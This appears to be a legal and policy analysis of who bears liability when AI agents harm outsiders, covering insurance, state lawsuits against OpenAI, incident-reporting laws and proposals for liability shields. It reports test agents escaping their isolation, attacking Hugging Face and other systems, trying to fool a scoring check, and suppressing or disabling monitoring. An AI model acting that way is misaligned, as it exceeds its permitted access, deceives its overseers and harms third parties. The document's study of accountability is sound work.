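Verisk's generative AI exclusions probably cover agents. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create "content or responses", such as text or code. An agent's commands are text created by a model. A policyholder could argue that badly set permissions, not generated content, caused its loss, and courts tend to read unclear exclusions against the insurer.

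The new exclusions make little difference for the kinds of harm in the 2026 incidents. Standard general liability policies already excluded electronic data from tangible property, so they would have paid little for deleted databases or copied files. The exclusions matter more if an agent causes physical damage or publishes a libel, which these policies normally cover. A business whose agent wrote something like the attack on Shambaugh might no longer be covered.

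A victim's own cyber or property insurance may also cover business interruption involving AI, according to Jones Day. An insurer that pays such a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, so it might take an AI company to court even if the victim doesn't want to.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, its prospectus said that customers and users could bring claims over the actions of rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), a September report based on a copy Reuters had seen. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. The filing also covers models that escaped testing, according to Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026).

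Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic described agents that have deep access to customers' systems and could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse. The company said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. It also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate".

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's IPO prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that insurance did not fully cover. The settlement did not involve agents, but it shows that a large claim can exceed an AI company's insurance.

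Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company's present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to Zeballos-Roig in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

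Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a large claim is. The remark about liability caps deserves more attention, because Anthropic would normally benefit if customers believed the caps would hold.

### The price comparison, party by party

The table applies to a case where the shop owner's agent runs on its provider's servers, the provider licensed the model from a separate developer, and an outside firm tested the agent before release.

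| Rule | Shop owner (user) | Provider (deployer) | Model developer | Testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer liability, if courts extend it to software | Possible, but she didn't control how the agent worked | The most likely employer | Unlikely | No |
| Authorisation or later approval, if courts extend it to software | Only if she uses the file knowing how the agent got it | Only if it approves the login | No | No |
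| Electronic-agent statutes | Can bind her to purchases, not make her liable for the break-in | No help to the rival | No help to the rival | No help to the rival |
| Own carelessness | Weak claim, since she asked only for prices | Strongest claim, especially after earlier complaints | Possible if it knew the model did this and gave no warning | Possible if it missed an obvious fault, though its duty to strangers is uncertain |
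| Contract terms | Can recover little from the provider and may have to indemnify it | Its cap doesn't limit the rival's claim | Its contract with the provider may shift the loss | Its contract with the provider may shift the loss |
| Contribution | Owes a share only if she is liable herself | Can claim shares from others at fault | May owe a share | May owe a share, if it can pay |
| Insurance | Her general liability policy may exclude AI | A technology errors policy may pay | A technology errors policy may pay | A technology errors policy may pay |

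## Investigations, reporting duties and the dispute over a liability shield

All of these claims depend on a victim who knows about the intrusion, can tell whose agent caused it and is willing to sue. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic contacted them. Hugging Face knew who had attacked it, but a non-profit, LASST, filed the first lawsuit.

A state attorney general can subpoena documents and ask a court to impose penalties or order a company to change how it works, even if none of the office's own computers were damaged. Any penalties usually go to the government rather than to the victims.

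### The states' letter and Alabama's subpoena

On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa and including Alabama, Florida, Pennsylvania and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and preserve 11 categories of records, ranging from the break-in to staff complaints about safeguards. They also wanted it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way". They wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but did not name a statute.

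Such a letter can't force a company to stop testing. The demand to preserve records has more practical effect, because a company that destroys evidence after the warning risks court sanctions if somebody later sues.

Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws. Consumer law does not easily cover a break-in at another company, so Alabama's best approach is probably to compare what OpenAI told its customers about safety with what it did.

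### California's lawsuit

Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report that Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for binding security commitments. These included an internal committee to review each model's safety. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to BBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

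The suit's two legal grounds are the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. LASST also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but the attorney general, unlike LASST, doesn't have to show that he lost money. Public nuisance means interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share. Neither ground requires the state to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's computers, so California avoids the main weakness of a hacking claim.

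The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own account supports part of this, since its staff had noticed warning signs in May and June. To prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, the state will have to show that it ignored the signs rather than missed them.

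California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. The obvious evidence is the monitoring that OpenAI left off in July. Bonta also cites OpenAI's admission in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

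The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state says the company admitted to Bonta's office. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some news reports described the 80 incidents as escapes, but losing control of an agent could mean something much milder than a break-in. The complaint does describe some serious cases, including alleged unauthorised access to, or attacks on, foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

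The state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If a court agrees, OpenAI's openness with the three outside researchers in August will look more selective.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other companies' models did break into outside systems, but that doesn't answer the allegation about the withheld details.

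California is seeking an order that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants improperly obtained money returned, any profits surrendered, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. Courts can count misleading communications instead, which can produce a far larger sum, so the deception claim could cost OpenAI much more than the escapes. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties calculated this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh.

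The nuisance claim is less certain. Nuisance claims usually concern a lasting condition, such as the lead paint in old houses that paint makers had to help remove after *People v. ConAgra* (2017). The attack on Hugging Face lasted two and a half days, so OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to abate. California answers that the danger comes from the continuing tests, not from that one attack.

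On 22 November Bonta defended the case in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No judge had ruled on the claims by then. Even if Bonta wins on every claim, Hugging Face might not recover its repair costs, because restitution returns money that a defendant wrongly obtained, and OpenAI obtained none from Hugging Face.

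### The Federal Trade Commission and Senator Hawley

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In early October it planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI developers, including Anthropic, about risks to consumers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. At a Reuters event on 25 September he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", Brinsa reports. Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it had followed its instructions. That isn't true of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had told each agent to use only one specified weakness. But his conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, because a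 company can be responsible for a tool that doesn't follow its instructions, just as a carmaker can be responsible for brakes that don't respond.

Ferguson also suggested that the FTC's power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. He has been cautious about the agency's reach before, dissenting in 2024 from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson argued that an unfairness claim needs proof of substantial injury and shouldn't punish a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. A developer whose own test agents attack a third party can't use the second argument, because no customer misused the tool.

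Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has opened an investigation into the break-ins, Tucker reports. Congressional investigators can demand records and question executives in public, but they can't fine a company or compensate a victim. Their findings could still help others sue.

### Which incidents companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

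- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident;
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

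Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the attack on Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the last kind could apply. There is a reasonable argument that it did, because OpenAI's agents got round their isolation and tried to fool a check they expected in the scoring, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. It is harder to say whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to decide. If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. A regulator might argue that OpenAI discovered it earlier, when staff found the message board or the intrusion into an internal service.

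SB 53 almost certainly did not require Anthropic to report the three break-ins it disclosed in July, because they caused no known injury and Anthropic found no sign that its models were hiding what they did. A model can therefore enter a third party's live database during a test without triggering the law's reporting duty.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but Meta did not, sets deadlines that run from when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other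 serious harm to health or property.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which would have given OpenAI until 25 July to report it. But the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. The duty to report would therefore depend mainly on the small part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The AI Office could not fine providers such as OpenAI until 2 August 2026, after the attack.

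| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify? | Arguably, as deception of the developer | Probably for GPT-5.6 Sol, doubtful for the unreleased model |
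| Did Anthropic's break-ins qualify? | Almost certainly not | Only if the model was already on the market and the breach was serious |
| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, so a victim couldn't find out by asking the state for them. Data-breach laws require warnings, but they put the duty on the company that held the data. Under the EU's data protection law, that company must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It can't do either if it doesn't know about the breach.

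Anthropic contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered, although neither reporting rule required it to. A law could require developers to tell the owner of any system their agents enter without permission. This would cost little, and the owner could then change its passwords, warn its customers and decide whether to sue.

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A report to a regulator may establish what happened without explaining why. Under the EU's code, the report should include an analysis of the root cause, but the provider writes it. METR wants AI companies to log all serious incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, deeper investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents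 deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would work.

Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner through a narrower first inquiry.

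The August review of OpenAI fell well short of this, since the researchers could not question the main model and their agreed list of questions left out the safeguards. METR's plan would fix both problems if companies accepted it, but investigators could not require access from a company that refused. California's complaint suggests that even a subpoena may not obtain everything investigators request. The plan would work better if the law gave investigators a right of access.

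American air-crash investigations offer a useful model for investigating harm caused by AI agents. The National Transportation Safety Board can compel evidence, but federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear its findings. Victims can still sue and prove their case with other evidence.

### What the companies have asked for

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and shouldn't get one. The requests on record are more mixed. In an essay a few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026). He was asking for relief from antitrust law, which can punish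 competitors for agreeing to slow down together. The waiver would not have stopped Hugging Face, or anyone else an agent harmed, from suing.

OpenAI has come closer to asking for a real shield. Bracken notes that it backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, to limit liability for harm involving AI. The bill would protect developers from claims over disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage, if the developers had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which was too small. Altman's public request in September was for rules rather than immunity. He asked governments to "understand and put guardrails around this technology".

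Bessent says AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate". He called the attack on Hugging Face the responsibility of OpenAI's management and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked (Pringle, 2026, *Scott Bessent says hyperscalers, not government, must take the fall*). His view carries political weight, but it doesn't give a victim a claim that the courts would otherwise reject. Ferguson was also wary of the antitrust request. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

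Two federal bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to developer liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. The RISE Act, from the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish details of how those tools work. Neither bill is aimed at cases in which an agent attacks third parties during a test. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

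### Whether a shield would help

The best argument for a liability shield is that lawsuits could discourage disclosure, which also worries Ramakrishnan. Anthropic searched its test records, but if companies stop doing such searches, victims and other developers won't learn what those records show.

A second argument for a shield is that if one failed test could lead to ruinous claims, a company might test less and release a model it understands poorly. Supporters also fear that large claims would slow useful products or drive out small companies that can't buy insurance. They can point to Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post, which many people credit with helping the internet to grow. But those posts are other people's words, whereas a test agent acts for the company that runs it.

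The main argument against a shield is that companies take more care when they pay for the harm they cause. In the price-comparison example, a provider that had to compensate victims would spend $150,000 on a block to avoid paying them $540,000. With full immunity, it would save the $150,000 by leaving the block out, although concern for its reputation and the threat of state lawsuits might still lead it to install one. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests without a court order, which shows that these other pressures can work, but they depend on somebody finding out.

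An even stronger objection is that a shield would leave third parties uncompensated for losses from experiments that mainly benefit other people. A customer can refuse to use a risky agent or bargain over the terms, but Hugging Face had no such choice before OpenAI's agents arrived. The claims that a shield would remove are also weak already, because the law rarely compensates purely financial loss. That makes it harder for companies to argue that they need more protection.

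The arguments about disclosure and testing justify much narrower protection than immunity. Lawmakers could keep independent investigators' reports out of damages suits, as they do for air crashes, and reduce penalties for companies that promptly notify their victims. If they also wanted to cap claims after a disaster, they could follow the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It limits what the American nuclear industry pays for an accident but requires reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a common fund, so that people living near a reactor can claim compensation.
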